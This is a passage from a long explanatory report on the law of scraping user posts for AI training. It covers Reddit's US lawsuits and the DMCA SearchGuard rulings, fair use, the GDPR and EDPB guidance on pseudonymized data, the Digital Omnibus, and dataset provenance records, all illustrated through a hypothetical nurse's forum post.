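Anthropic can probably raise preemption again as a defense in state court. The ruling against X would help Anthropic there, because Reddit is also using a contract to forbid the copying of posts that its users own. Reddit can reply that its complaint is also about its servers and its privacy promises. The server claim may be hard to prove, because trespass to chattels in California requires actual or threatened harm to the computer system, and 100,000 visits over many months is very little traffic for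 a site with 100 million visitors a day.

### Reddit v. SerpApi and Perplexity

Reddit's other lawsuit concerns text that scrapers took from Google. On 22 October 2025 it sued three scraping companies (SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy) and the AI search company Perplexity in a federal court in New York. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that in two weeks of July 2025 the three scrapers opened almost three billion Google results pages containing Reddit material. Reddit also says that it set a trap by publishing a test post that only Google's search engine could reach, and that the post's contents soon appeared in Perplexity's answers.

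Perplexity allegedly used the text to answer questions rather than to train a model, but the legal theory would also apply if a company scraped the same results pages for training data.

That theory comes from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law aimed largely at the piracy of films and software. Section 1201 forbids people to bypass a technical barrier that controls access to a copyrighted work, or to supply tools for doing so. The barrier here is SearchGuard, which Google introduced in January 2025. It tests unfamiliar visitors by sending them a small piece of code. An ordinary browser runs the code without the person noticing, but most bots fail the test. SerpApi allegedly solves it once with a request that looks legitimate, then shares the resulting pass among machines that haven't taken the test.

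The DMCA is useful to Reddit because Section 1203 lets "any person injured" by a violation sue. SerpApi argued that this should cover only copyright owners. Perplexity argued that it had only bought scraped data and hadn't bypassed anything, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026).

On 31 July 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of the case proceed. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) goes through the ruling claim by claim. Because this was a motion to dismiss, Engelmayer asked only whether Reddit's account, if true, would amount to a violation. He decided the main points as follows:

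- Reddit can sue. Its staff have written tens of thousands of posts and comments, which Reddit does own. It had also plausibly lost money, because Perplexity had no reason to buy a license while it could buy scraped results.

- Some of the excerpts on Google's pages are probably creative enough for copyright. The rule that short phrases have no protection applies to names and slogans of a few words, and many of these excerpts run to several sentences.

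- A barrier can control access even if it lets every human through. Engelmayer compared it to a front door with facial recognition that opens for the people who live there.

- Perplexity may have done some of the bypassing itself, since Reddit alleges that it set up and ran the searches.

SearchGuard also has to operate with the copyright owners' authority. The argument for a post by marshlight is that she gave Reddit a broad license when she accepted the User Agreement, and Reddit's contract with Google requires Google to protect the content. Engelmayer thought this was plausibly enough, even though nobody had asked marshlight about SearchGuard. The license that lets Reddit sell her post therefore also helps it sue people who haven't paid.

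Engelmayer dismissed a claim under a separate part of Section 1201 that protects works against copying, because SearchGuard controls only who gets in. He also dismissed the state claims for unfair competition and unjust enrichment as preempted, but allowed a conspiracy claim to continue. Thompson had reached the opposite result on an unjust enrichment claim by the same plaintiff, treating the bypassing of safeguards as part of what took the claim beyond copyright. Engelmayer thought that circumvention didn't change the nature of a claim about copying. Judge Sidney Stein had also found an unjust enrichment claim preempted, in a dispute between the publisher Ziff Davis and OpenAI, according to Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* (2025).

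Stein's *Opinion & Order* (2025) also limits the reach of the DMCA theory. Ziff Davis had argued that OpenAI bypassed a barrier by ignoring robots.txt. Stein rejected this because a robots.txt file is only a request that crawlers stay away, like a sign on a lawn. A small forum that relies on robots.txt would therefore struggle to bring a claim under Section 1201, while one that can afford a working anti-bot system might succeed.

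The case against SerpApi and Perplexity is still at an early stage. The most recent dispute was over Perplexity's choice of lawyers. Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit* reports that Perplexity gave up trying to hire a firm that had previously represented Reddit.

### Why Google lost over the same barrier

Google had filed its own suit against SerpApi in a California federal court in December 2025. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the whole complaint on 20 July 2026, eleven days before Engelmayer's ruling. The two judges reached different results but agreed on some points.

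| Question | Google v. SerpApi | Reddit v. SerpApi |
|---|---|---|
| Can a company sue over works it doesn't own? | Yes | Yes |
| Does disguising bots to pass SearchGuard count as bypassing it? | Yes, if the allegations are true | Yes, if the allegations are true |
| Does SearchGuard protect copyrighted works? | Not when a results page contains none | Plausibly, since some Reddit excerpts are original enough |
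| Did the copyright owners authorize it? | Google hadn't alleged enough to show this | Plausibly, through the User Agreement and Reddit's license with Google |

Google can't refile the part of its claim that covers search results without copyrighted content. It had described its results as links and information gathered from the web, "often" accompanied by a box that "may contain some copyrighted content". PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* quotes the judge's conclusion that, without such content, SearchGuard can't be said to control access to a protected work. Reddit avoided this problem by suing only over pages that contained Reddit material.

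Google lost on pages that do include copyrighted material because Gonzalez Rogers found no facts suggesting that SearchGuard operated "with the authority of the copyright owner[s]", as quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismisses Google's DMCA anti-circumvention claim v. SerpApi* (2026). Google had said that it held licenses but hadn't described their terms. Reddit did describe the terms of its own licenses, so Engelmayer wrote that "the Google Decision is not to the contrary", in a passage that Pixel Envy's *SerpApi's Motion to Dismiss Reddit Lawsuit Fails* takes from Ars Technica.

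In July, the two rulings differed mainly because one company had given more detail than the other. That explanation became less convincing on 9 November, when Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Google's revised complaint. Google had now cited its license from Reddit, two unnamed partners and its own privacy policy, but she ruled that none of the four showed permission from copyright owners. Both judges have considered the agreement between Reddit and Google, and only one found it sufficient. Reddit may have been better placed to explain what its users had agreed to, but the judges may also disagree about how specific an owner's permission must be. If they do, an appeals court may eventually have to decide.

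*Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (Schwartz, 2026) stresses that Judge Gonzalez Rogers did not declare SerpApi's scraping lawful. She gave Google until 30 November to amend its complaint again. If it did not, she would dismiss the case for good.

If either plaintiff wins, scrapers could owe enormous damages. Section 1201 sets damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. SerpApi, whose revenue is a few million dollars a year, has calculated that it would owe at least $7.06 trillion on Google's figures. At $200 a page, the defendants in Reddit's case would owe $600 billion for three billion results pages. No court is likely to award sums this large, and a pass shared among thousands of machines might count as one act or as thousands. But even a tiny fraction of these sums would bankrupt most scraping companies, so they have a strong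 reason to settle.

The rulings also give platforms a reason to write more detailed contracts. internetcases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* suggests that companies will be in a stronger position if their licenses specify permitted uses, security duties and the authority to install barriers.

### What the book rulings settle for posts

The best-known American rulings on AI training are about books. In June 2025 Alsup, the judge who had ruled against X, decided that Anthropic's use of books to train Claude was fair use, a defense that allows some copying without permission. He also decided that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not fair use, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar lawsuit because the authors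 had offered too little evidence that its models harmed the market for their books. He warned that in many circumstances such training would be illegal.

A developer that trained on forum posts would probably find it easier to argue that it caused no market harm than one that trained on novels. Novelists sell their books and might lose readers to large numbers of machine-written novels, but the nurse was never going to sell her question. Companies do license posts in bulk, as the price of Google's license shows, but both judges refused to count lost fees for AI training as harm to the authors. A court might see this differently for posts because companies already pay for them. Even then, the lost fee would have gone to Reddit, while the right to sue for infringement would still belong to the person who wrote the post.

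The book rulings are less helpful to anyone who re-hosts a corpus. Anthropic and Meta copied books for training but didn't publish them. Someone who uploads the full text of a billion posts gives readers a substitute for the originals, which is harder to defend as fair use. The rulings also leave open how to treat text from an unofficial archive. Like a pirated novel, a torrent of Reddit's history is distributed without the writers' permission, but anyone could read the original posts for free.

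The rulings also don't decide Reddit's own lawsuits. Fair use is a defense to copyright infringement but, as Rijo notes, not to breach of contract. Whether it helps against a claim under Section 1201 is less clear, because appeals courts disagree about whether bypassing a barrier is illegal when it doesn't lead to infringement. Engelmayer didn't have to decide that question. A finding of fair use also wouldn't protect the nurse's privacy, because her manager could recognize her just as easily in a lawfully copied post.

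### Protecting users or collecting a toll

Reddit's argument that it is protecting users is strongest on deletion. If a user deletes a post on Reddit, Google has to delete it too, but a customer of SerpApi may keep its copy indefinitely. Engelmayer accepted that scrapers could damage Reddit's reputation by undermining the deletion feature, which helps people speak openly about subjects such as addiction and fertility.

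Mike Masnick, who writes the technology blog Techdirt, sees the lawsuits as part of a wider effort to charge for access to the open web. He points out that users hold the copyright in their posts and that SerpApi scraped Google, not Reddit. In his view, barriers meant for AI companies also shut out everyone else. SerpApi makes a similar case in *Reddit's lawsuit is a dangerous attempt to expand platform power*, accusing Reddit of protecting its revenue. SerpApi has an obvious interest in making this argument, and it also charges for access, at about $9 to $25 per 1,000 searches. Google's own search API for outside developers costs $5 per 1,000, but it has a daily limit, no longer accepts new customers and will close on 1 January 2027.

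Reddit's own account of its losses gives the critics some support. Part of the harm it alleges is that Perplexity didn't buy a license. With a license, Perplexity could have obtained the nurse's post with Reddit's permission, and she would have had no more say than before. She would have benefited somewhat from the deletion notices, but any damages Reddit wins will go to the company, not to her.

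A court order against SerpApi or Anthropic wouldn't remove anything from the Reddit archives that people already share as torrents. An order might make future scraping riskier for companies with money to lose, and the university researchers who lost access in 2023 might find it even harder to get data without a contract.

Reddit could make its argument more convincing by adopting a setting like Automattic's that lets users keep their posts out of its licenses. It would have less data to sell, but it could then say that its licensees, unlike scrapers, respect users' refusals.

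## What European data protection law requires of scrapers and dataset users

In the American lawsuits, users' privacy matters mainly as part of the platform's argument. The GDPR instead gives rights to the person the information is about, regardless of who owns the wording or runs the website. If the nurse lives in the EU, she may have a claim against a company that has never dealt with her or the forum. But the GDPR covers only personal data, and a company that holds posts without usernames may argue that they aren't personal data.

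### Whether a pseudonymized corpus is personal data

The leading case, *EDPS v SRB*, arose from the failure of Spain's Banco Popular in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks, took charge of the bank, and many investors lost their money. The SRB later invited them to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte with a code in place of each name, and only the SRB could connect the codes to people. Several investors complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

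On 4 September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that a personal opinion, as an expression of someone's thinking, relates to that person. It also held that pseudonymized data are not personal data for everyone in every case. The comments in the case were personal data for the Single Resolution Board, which had the key linking them to individuals, but might not be for Deloitte if the safeguards really prevented it from identifying anyone.

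The SRB should still have told the investors, when it collected their comments, who would receive them. It knew who the investors were at that point, so its duty didn't depend on whether Deloitte could identify them. The Court overturned a lower court's judgment that had favored the SRB and sent the case back.

The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines draw heavily on this ruling and rule out two ways around it. A contractor that processes a corpus on a developer's behalf must treat it as personal data if the developer can identify the people in it, even if the contractor can't. If a holder is reasonably likely to pass the data to someone who may be able to identify people, the data become personal for the holder too. So a company that receives a coded corpus and uploads it to a public site can't rely on its own inability to identify anyone.

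The duty to inform applies somewhat differently to scrapers because they get posts from a website, whereas the SRB got the comments directly from the investors. A separate article of the GDPR, with more exceptions, governs what scrapers must tell people. But a scraper usually collects posts with their usernames and links, so replacing those with codes afterwards presumably doesn't cancel the duties it already had.

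### The three criteria and the nurse's post

The same draft sets out three criteria for testing whether data are anonymous. Data that meet all three are safely anonymous. Data that fail one may still be anonymous, but the holder has to investigate further.

- No Record Isolation means that no combination of details in the data belongs to only one person. All the information known to come from one person counts as a single record. If a dataset gives marshlight the same code throughout, all her posts form one record, which makes it more likely to be unique.

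- No Linkage means that nobody can connect a record to information about the same person elsewhere. Data are likely to meet this criterion if nobody has recorded the information anywhere else. A scraped post has a poor chance, because it was on a website first.

- No Inference means that nobody can use the data to draw a "specific and meaningful" conclusion. Such a conclusion concerns an identifiable person, could affect her, and depends on the data rather than on general knowledge. One way to test this is to remove her record and see whether the conclusion still follows. Without the nurse's post, a reader could still learn from other members that night shifts are hard for people with multiple sclerosis, but not that this particular nurse has the disease.

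Suppose the holder replaces marshlight with a code, removes the link and masks the town. The holder gives one copy to a company that studies fatigue, which keeps the file secure and shares it with nobody. The holder puts another copy online.

| Criterion | Private recipient | Public download |
|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | Fails, because her age, job, shifts and diagnosis probably fit nobody else in the data | Fails for the same reason |
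| No Linkage | Fails while the thread or an archived copy is online, because an analyst can search for one of her sentences | Fails, and readers who know her can also use what they know |
| No Inference | Depends on whether the analysts can link the post to her | Fails, because her manager can learn her diagnosis |

The private recipient's copy could still be anonymous for that company if identification is unlikely in practice. The EDPB gives the example of a research institute that holds a table of medical data under strong security. The institute considers who might obtain the table through hacking, error or an official demand, and concludes that people who know the patients are extremely unlikely to be among them. The fatigue company could similarly argue that the ward manager is extremely unlikely to obtain its copy.

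The company would find it harder to dismiss a web search, which the draft explicitly counts as a means of identification. It couldn't rely on its analysts' lack of interest in finding the nurse, because motives change and people identify others by accident. A contract that forbids searching would help, but the draft doesn't treat a contractual ban like a legal one. A search that leads only to the name marshlight would still identify her, because under the draft, identifying someone means distinguishing her from others so that she can be treated differently, which doesn't require her legal name. The company's argument is plausible only if the thread has disappeared from the web and from the archives, or if the holder has rewritten the post thoroughly.

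The public copy is personal data because colleagues, neighbors and partners can download it, and the EDPB lists them among the people whose knowledge may matter to identifying someone.

Under the GDPR, if even one person in a corpus is identifiable, the holder has to treat the entire dataset as containing personal data unless it handles the anonymous records separately. An attack that works against only one person can be enough to make the data personal, provided that the attacker can tell which result to trust. In one of the draft's examples, someone infers the salaries of a large organization's employees but gets only one right and can't tell which, so the attack doesn't count. By this standard, an automated attack with very low precision might not make a corpus personal data, but one that ranks its matches reliably would.

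A holder can't permanently settle whether people in its data are identifiable, because identification becomes easier over time. The EDPB expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of identification further, and the experiments on Hacker News users and the Anthropic interviews support this. The EDPB also warns organizations not to describe data as "anonymous" or "de-identified" when people are still identifiable. The Reddit and Discord datasets that were pseudonymized but described as anonymized would need different descriptions.

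The European Data Protection Board concluded in Opinion 28/2024 (December 2024) that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. To treat the model as anonymous, the developer has to show that people are very unlikely to obtain personal data from it, through either a deliberate attack or ordinary questions.

### Who is responsible when a dataset changes hands

The EDPB's draft scraping guidelines cover private organizations that scrape data for generative AI, hire someone to scrape it, or reuse a dataset someone else has scraped. A developer that downloads a Reddit archive is responsible for how it uses the archive, and in principle the original scraper isn't responsible for that use. If the two plan the dataset together and agree on what to collect, they share responsibility for both the scraping and the training.

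A developer therefore needs its own legal basis and can't assume that a dataset is lawful because it is easy to download. Under Opinion 28/2024, companies that adopt somebody else's model should also make an appropriate check of whether its developer broke the law in training it. If so, regulators can order the developer to delete the dataset or even the model. But if the finished model is truly anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to its later use, so the unlawful training shouldn't make that use unlawful.

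The EDPB's draft guidelines on scraping don't cover organizations that scrape and supply datasets without training models themselves, which leaves out many people who re-host posts, such as volunteer archivists. They don't cover university researchers either, although the EDPB published separate draft guidelines on scientific research in April 2026. The GDPR can still apply to all of these groups. It can apply to organizations outside the EU, but only if they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behavior, so it may not apply to an American hobbyist who uploads a forum archive.

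### Consent and legitimate interest

The GDPR requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. The EDPB thinks scrapers "most probably" can't rely on consent, because they have no relationship with the people whose data they collect and usually can't contact them all. The absence of a robots.txt file doesn't count as consent.

Most companies rely instead on legitimate interest, which permits processing without consent if it passes a three-part test:

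1. The company must have a legitimate interest, which means one that is lawful, clearly described and real. Developing a chatbot to assist users can qualify. A company that hasn't decided what its model is for should at least explain whether its aim is commercial or scientific, and whether the model is for internal use.

2. The processing must be necessary. It isn't if something less intrusive would work equally well, such as a narrower collection, pseudonymized posts or synthetic data. A developer that only wants examples of conversational English would struggle to explain why it needs a multiple sclerosis forum.

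3. The interests and rights of the people in the data must not outweigh the company's interest. This depends on how sensitive the data are, how much the company collects, what could happen to people as a result, and what they could reasonably expect.

The first part is easy to pass, so most disputes are about the other two. The draft uses two websites to illustrate users' reasonable expectations. Users can reasonably expect AI developers to scrape what they upload to a site that anyone can read, that doesn't prohibit scraping, and that warns them it may happen. They can't reasonably expect this on a site that uses robots.txt and CAPTCHAs and says it doesn't allow AI development with its users' data. The operator of a small forum therefore has considerable influence over its members' legal position.

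If the balance favors the people in the data, the company can try to change it with safeguards beyond those the law already requires. It could exclude older posts, delete unnecessary details early, or publish a list of the sites it scrapes. It could also let people object before collection begins and without giving reasons.

The draft also suggests excluding data that users don't realize are accessible, such as timestamps that a site sends to software but doesn't show to ordinary visitors. APIs often supply such data, so a regulator won't necessarily consider an official API a safer source, even if using it breaks no platform rule.

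In one example, a company that collects public voice recordings for a voice generator and takes no steps to protect them can't rely on legitimate interest. In another, the developer of a text model generally can, but it takes several precautions. It uses only freely accessible sources where people have clearly made the content public themselves, and it leaves out copyrighted work if the owner has objected to data mining. It also limits memorization, restricts harmful outputs, helps people exercise their rights and names its sources. A developer that downloaded an unfiltered Reddit archive and took none of these precautions would be much closer to the voice company.

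### What scrapers should leave out and whom they should tell

The GDPR requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need. The EDPB concludes that scrapers should exclude sites whose owners clearly object to scraping through robots.txt, ai.txt, CAPTCHAs or similar measures. A scraper that ignores robots.txt, which Judge Stein treated as a mere request, would therefore weaken its legal basis in Europe. Scrapers should also exclude sites used mainly by minors and sites that by their nature contain certain sensitive data.

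A scraper normally has to tell people individually that it has their data, but not if this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The EDPB doesn't want companies to use this exception routinely. It asks them to weigh the effort against the effect on people of not being told, considering the dataset as a whole. Two examples show where the line might fall:

| | Open forums and social media | Closed group |
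|---|---|---|
| People | Thousands or millions | 5,000 |
| Age of the data | Up to 20 years | The last two years |
| Direct identifiers | None | Full names, email addresses and participant IDs |
| What the developer must do | Publish a notice, and take steps such as excluding pages that identify people directly | Inform each person |

A public notice should explain why the company collected the data, what kinds it holds, where they came from and what rights people have. Good practice is to include a searchable list of web addresses and the dates of collection. A company that bought or downloaded the dataset should also provide a way to contact whoever scraped it.

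The nurse is closer to the first example, since she posted on an open forum under an invented name. She would probably get only a notice on the website of a company she had never heard of. The people in the closed group would each get a message because the developer has their addresses. It is sensible to consider the effort of notifying people, but people who hide their identities to discuss an illness may be the last to learn that someone has copied the discussion. The second example doesn't establish that scraping a closed group is lawful, and elsewhere the draft lists excluding content behind a login as one way to reduce the harm.

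### Health data

The GDPR generally bans the use of information about health, ethnicity, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and some other subjects. A company that wants to use such data needs an exception to the ban as well as a legal basis. One exception covers information that a person has "manifestly" made public. A scraper could argue that this applies to the nurse's diagnosis, since she chose to write about it on an open page, but she might reply that she made it public only for marshlight. The exception can't cover her brother's diagnosis, because he didn't publish it.

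General web crawls inevitably collect some health data by accident. To address this, the EDPB draws on *GC and Others*, a 2019 ruling about search engines. The Court of Justice found that the ban on processing sensitive data applies to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", in practice when someone asks it to remove a result. The EDPB thinks similar reasoning could apply to scraping for AI if the activity resembles a search engine's and the company can't easily tell which data are sensitive. The collection must also be incidental, meaning that it happens despite real efforts to prevent it.

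Those efforts have to continue throughout the model's life. The company should filter its sources before collecting anything, immediately delete any sensitive data it finds, test whether attackers can extract such data from the model, and monitor the model's output after release. It should also delete sensitive data when someone makes a plausible request.

A developer could use this argument if the nurse had mentioned her diagnosis in a discussion about bicycles. The argument would be hard to make for a forum about multiple sclerosis, where health data are the main content and the developer could have excluded the site by name. Under the draft, a general-purpose scraper should probably never have collected her post.

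Both sets of guidelines are still consultation drafts, so the final versions may differ. Even final guidelines don't bind courts, though national regulators usually follow them.

### Objecting and asking for erasure

When a company relies on legitimate interest, people can object for reasons connected to their own situation. The company then has to stop using their data unless it has compelling grounds to continue. For example, a nurse whose posts were scraped could explain that her manager might recognize her. If her objection succeeds, she can also ask for erasure, and the company normally has a month to respond. Research archives can sometimes refuse erasure if it would seriously damage their work.

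Under the GDPR, an organization that has to erase personal data it made public must also take reasonable steps to tell other controllers that the person wants copies erased. A host that knows who downloaded a dataset could email them, but one that released it as an open torrent could do little more than post a notice.

A holder that can't tell who is in its data doesn't have to collect more information just to comply with the law. It can decline requests for access or erasure unless the person supplies enough detail to find the record. This means holders don't have to identify everyone in order to protect their privacy. But it also gives holders an incentive to discard the usernames and post ids that would let them find a record, while keeping text from which the nurse's manager could recognize her.

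### Courts and regulators

The most important European ruling on training with social media posts came from the Higher Regional Court in Cologne on 23 May 2025. The court refused a consumer organization's request for an urgent order to prevent Meta from training on adults' public posts from Facebook and Instagram. Meta planned to begin the training four days later. The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective alternative. It also accepted that the plan would involve large amounts of data, including sensitive data and information about third parties.

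Several of Meta's measures persuaded the court that the balance was still in the company's favor. Meta would use only posts that users had made public, which search engines could also find. It had announced its plans in 2024, users could object or make their posts private, and it would remove direct identifiers such as names and email addresses. For sensitive data about people other than a post's author, the court relied on *GC and Others* and held that the ban would apply once the person concerned asked for removal. In its later, stricter draft, the EDPB also expects a company to try to avoid collecting such data.

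The ruling came in urgent proceedings, so the court examined the case only in summary form. It is also less useful to someone who copies a forum from outside, because they can't notify users and give them a form as Meta could. In August 2025 a court in Schleswig-Holstein rejected a Dutch foundation's urgent request against Meta, but only because the foundation had waited too long. The court didn't decide whether the training was lawful.

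Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead regulator for many American companies because their European headquarters are in Dublin. Meta paused its AI training plans in 2024 at the commission's request and changed them before going ahead. In August 2024 the commission also took X to court over the use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok. X suspended its use of posts collected between 7 May and 1 August, and the case ended in September when X agreed to make the suspension permanent. In April 2025 the commission opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training. Such inquiries can lead to fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

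The X case also led to Opinion 28/2024, because the Irish commission asked the EDPB for a common European position on training.

Regulators have more readily fined companies that scrape social networks to identify or contact people. In December 2024, France's regulator fined KASPR €240,000. KASPR sold a browser extension that supplied contact details for people on LinkedIn, including some details it had collected from users who had limited who could see them. Three months earlier, the Dutch regulator fined Clearview AI €30.5 million for building a facial recognition database from photographs on the web, including social media. Clearview has no office in the EU and denies that the GDPR applies to it, so the fine may be hard to collect.

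These cases suggest that regulators are likely to get a large platform to change its plans, but are more likely to fine a company that helps customers find individuals. They provide little guidance on volunteers who re-host a forum.

### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed changes to several of these rules in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Member states agreed on their own version in the Council of the EU on 21 October 2026.

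| Subject | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Data are not personal for an organization merely because somebody else can identify the person | Definition unchanged |
| Pseudonymized data | The Commission could set criteria for when they stop being personal | Not personal for a third party that can't identify the person |
| AI training | A new article naming legitimate interest as a possible basis | A similar article, with references to safeguards and the right to object |
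| Sensitive data | A limited exception for data that remain in training sets despite precautions | Only incidental data allowed, with a duty to delete them or, failing that, keep them out of outputs |

The Commission's proposed definition of personal data would have been narrower than the Court's reading in *EDPS v SRB*. The Court takes likely recipients into account, but under the proposal, data wouldn't have become personal for a holder merely because a later recipient might identify someone. A host with a coded copy of the nurse's post might have been able to ignore the possibility that the manager would download it and identify the nurse.

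The EDPB and the EDPS opposed this in a joint opinion, arguing that the law should define "what personal data is, instead of what it is not", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the head of the EDPS, warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

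The Council's first compromise deleted the new definition and the article on pseudonymization (Agence Europe, *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR*). Digital rights groups welcomed the deletions in EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A second compromise, dated 15 April 2026, also rejected the article on AI training, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* treated the matter as settled. But on 3 September a new compromise restored the AI training article and added a rule on pseudonymized data, according to Tar's *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (2026).

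Under the pseudonymization rule in the October text, as *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes it, the GDPR would not apply to a recipient that can't identify anyone, but passing the data to someone who can would again count as processing personal data. Contractors would always remain subject to the GDPR. This is close to what the Court decided, so a company that publishes a pseudonymized corpus would gain little. A company that buys one and keeps it private might gain more certainty, depending on the guidance the EDPB would have to write.

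The article on AI training is more controversial. In noyb's *AI* (2026), the group's founder, Max Schrems, calls it "a digital expropriation of Europeans". noyb believes the article would automatically put AI companies' interests above people's rights, including for posts from decades ago. Cornelißen argues that companies would still have to pass the balancing test, because the article refers to the existing rule on legitimate interest. Cornelißen's reading seems more natural, but noyb has reason to worry, because companies would argue that lawmakers had already settled much of that test in their favor.

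noyb also objects that the added safeguards only repeat existing duties. This is largely right, since people can already object to processing based on legitimate interest. By Cornelißen's account, the right to object would now apply to AI processing on any legal basis, but this would add little for scrapers, since legitimate interest is the basis they nearly always use.

Other critics think the Council has changed too little. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), written in June before the AI article was restored, criticized the move of reforms from binding law into explanatory notes and EDPB guidance, which left the EDPB with more power. Restoring the article addresses part of that criticism.

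None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, though the German objections it describes concerned cookies and the lack of an impact assessment, not AI training. The European Parliament still had no position in late October (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*), and it expects to adopt one in February 2027. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Parliament, Council and Commission can negotiate a final text only after Parliament adopts its position, so the existing GDPR still applies in December 2026.

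### Whether scrapers can comply

Critics can argue that the current rules require things a scraper can't do. Someone who copies a billion posts doesn't know which ones concern health, which authors are children or who marshlight is. Finding out would mean examining people's posts more closely than training requires. If the nurse objects after training, the developer also has no reliable way to remove her post's influence from the model except by training a new one.

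The EDPB concedes much of this and calls it "not obvious" how scrapers can demonstrate compliance, but it insists that controllers must comply. Part of its answer is for them to take precautions before collecting data. A company may not be able to identify every sensitive post, but it can exclude patient forums, check robots.txt and skip content behind a login.

For problems that remain, the EDPB asks companies to do what is feasible. They can post a public notice instead of sending millions of messages, and their duties on incidental health data are limited to what they are able to do. Output filters are acceptable for now, but the EDPB expects companies to consider unlearning if it becomes reliable.

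This works well for the multiple sclerosis forum, which a company could exclude with one line in a list. It works less well for a general site such as Reddit, where people mention illnesses in forums about work, parenting or films. A company can't exclude all of those without giving up most of the site, and filters miss details that a post only implies. The EDPB's approach also requires a case-by-case assessment at almost every step, so companies can't be sure how much effort is enough. A small open-data project probably can't pay lawyers to document that assessment, as a large developer can.

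However, the difficulty of complying isn't a strong argument for exempting scrapers altogether. They chose a method that collects everything before anyone checks it, and the people whose data they collected had no say in that choice.

### The United Kingdom and California

British law is still close to the GDPR, and publishing something online doesn't remove it from the law's protection. After a consultation on generative AI, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office concluded in December 2024 that legitimate interest was the only legal basis likely to be available for training on scraped data. It called such scraping "invisible" processing, because people don't know about it, and said developers should explain why they couldn't get the data another way, such as by licensing it. The nurse's position in the UK would therefore be much the same as in the EU.

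California takes nearly the opposite approach. The California Consumer Privacy Act excludes "publicly available" information from its definition of personal information, including anything a business reasonably believes a person has lawfully made available to the general public. The nurse's post on an open forum would probably qualify, so she couldn't use the act to make a developer delete it. Even for information the act covers, its main right to deletion applies to what a business collected from the person herself, not to what it copied from elsewhere.

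The exclusion could also apply to her brother. It covers information that a person shared with someone who then disclosed it, unless the person who shared it had restricted it to a specific audience. If he told his sister about his diagnosis without asking her to keep it private, a developer could argue that her post made it publicly available too.

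## What provenance records would be workable

The nurse can't object or ask for erasure until she finds out who has her post. The holders may not know they have it, because any copying, merging or cleaning step can lose the information about where a text came from. Provenance records are meant to preserve that information, but most existing ones describe a whole dataset, or all of a model's training data, instead of individual posts.

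### What existing records cover

In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet, like the ones manufacturers supply with electronic components. The dataset's creators answer questions about why and how they collected the data, how they processed it and who will maintain the dataset. Some questions are about consent, such as whether people could withdraw it later. Dataset cards, the description pages on Hugging Face, are usually shorter and less structured.

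A candid datasheet doesn't necessarily help the people in the data. CommonPool's datasheet included a warning about sensitive data, but nobody could have learned from it that their own résumé was in the collection.

Croissant, a format that the engineering consortium MLCommons released in 2024, makes dataset descriptions readable by software. A Croissant file lists a dataset's files, columns, creators and license, so a program can load the data or search for datasets with a suitable license. The format can describe a column of links to the original posts but doesn't require one.

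The Data Provenance Initiative, the group behind *Consent in Crisis*, audits dataset licenses, and in 2023 it traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their origins. It found that popular hosting sites omitted the license more than 70% of the time, with error rates above 50%. Even a correct license may cover less than it seems to. CommonPool's license allows commercial use, although its creators intended the collection for academic research. It covers the table of links and captions but not the images. Similarly, the license on a forum corpus gives the compiler's terms for using it and doesn't show what marshlight agreed to.

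Businesses that trade data have their own provenance standards. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published a set in 2024 with fields for a dataset's source, history and permitted use. One field gives the location of any consent documents. Someone who scraped social media could fill in most of the fields but would have no consent documents to list.

Two laws now require records from model developers. One is the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the European Commission's AI Office. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the template as a six-page form. It covers public datasets, private data, scraped pages, users' data and synthetic data, as well as how the developer handles copyright opt-outs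 and illegal content. Developers need to give only rough sizes. For text, they choose between under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. Large developers list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken, so a small patient forum would probably not appear.

California's law, AB 2013, has applied since 1 January 2026 to generative AI systems released since January 2022. According to Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), developers must post a "high-level summary" that covers 12 subjects, including the sources of the datasets, the period of collection and the date of first use. The bill originally required "a description". According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), legislators softened the wording after companies objected that the bill was vague, hard to comply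 with and a threat to trade secrets.

| Record | What it describes | Who writes it | What the nurse could learn |
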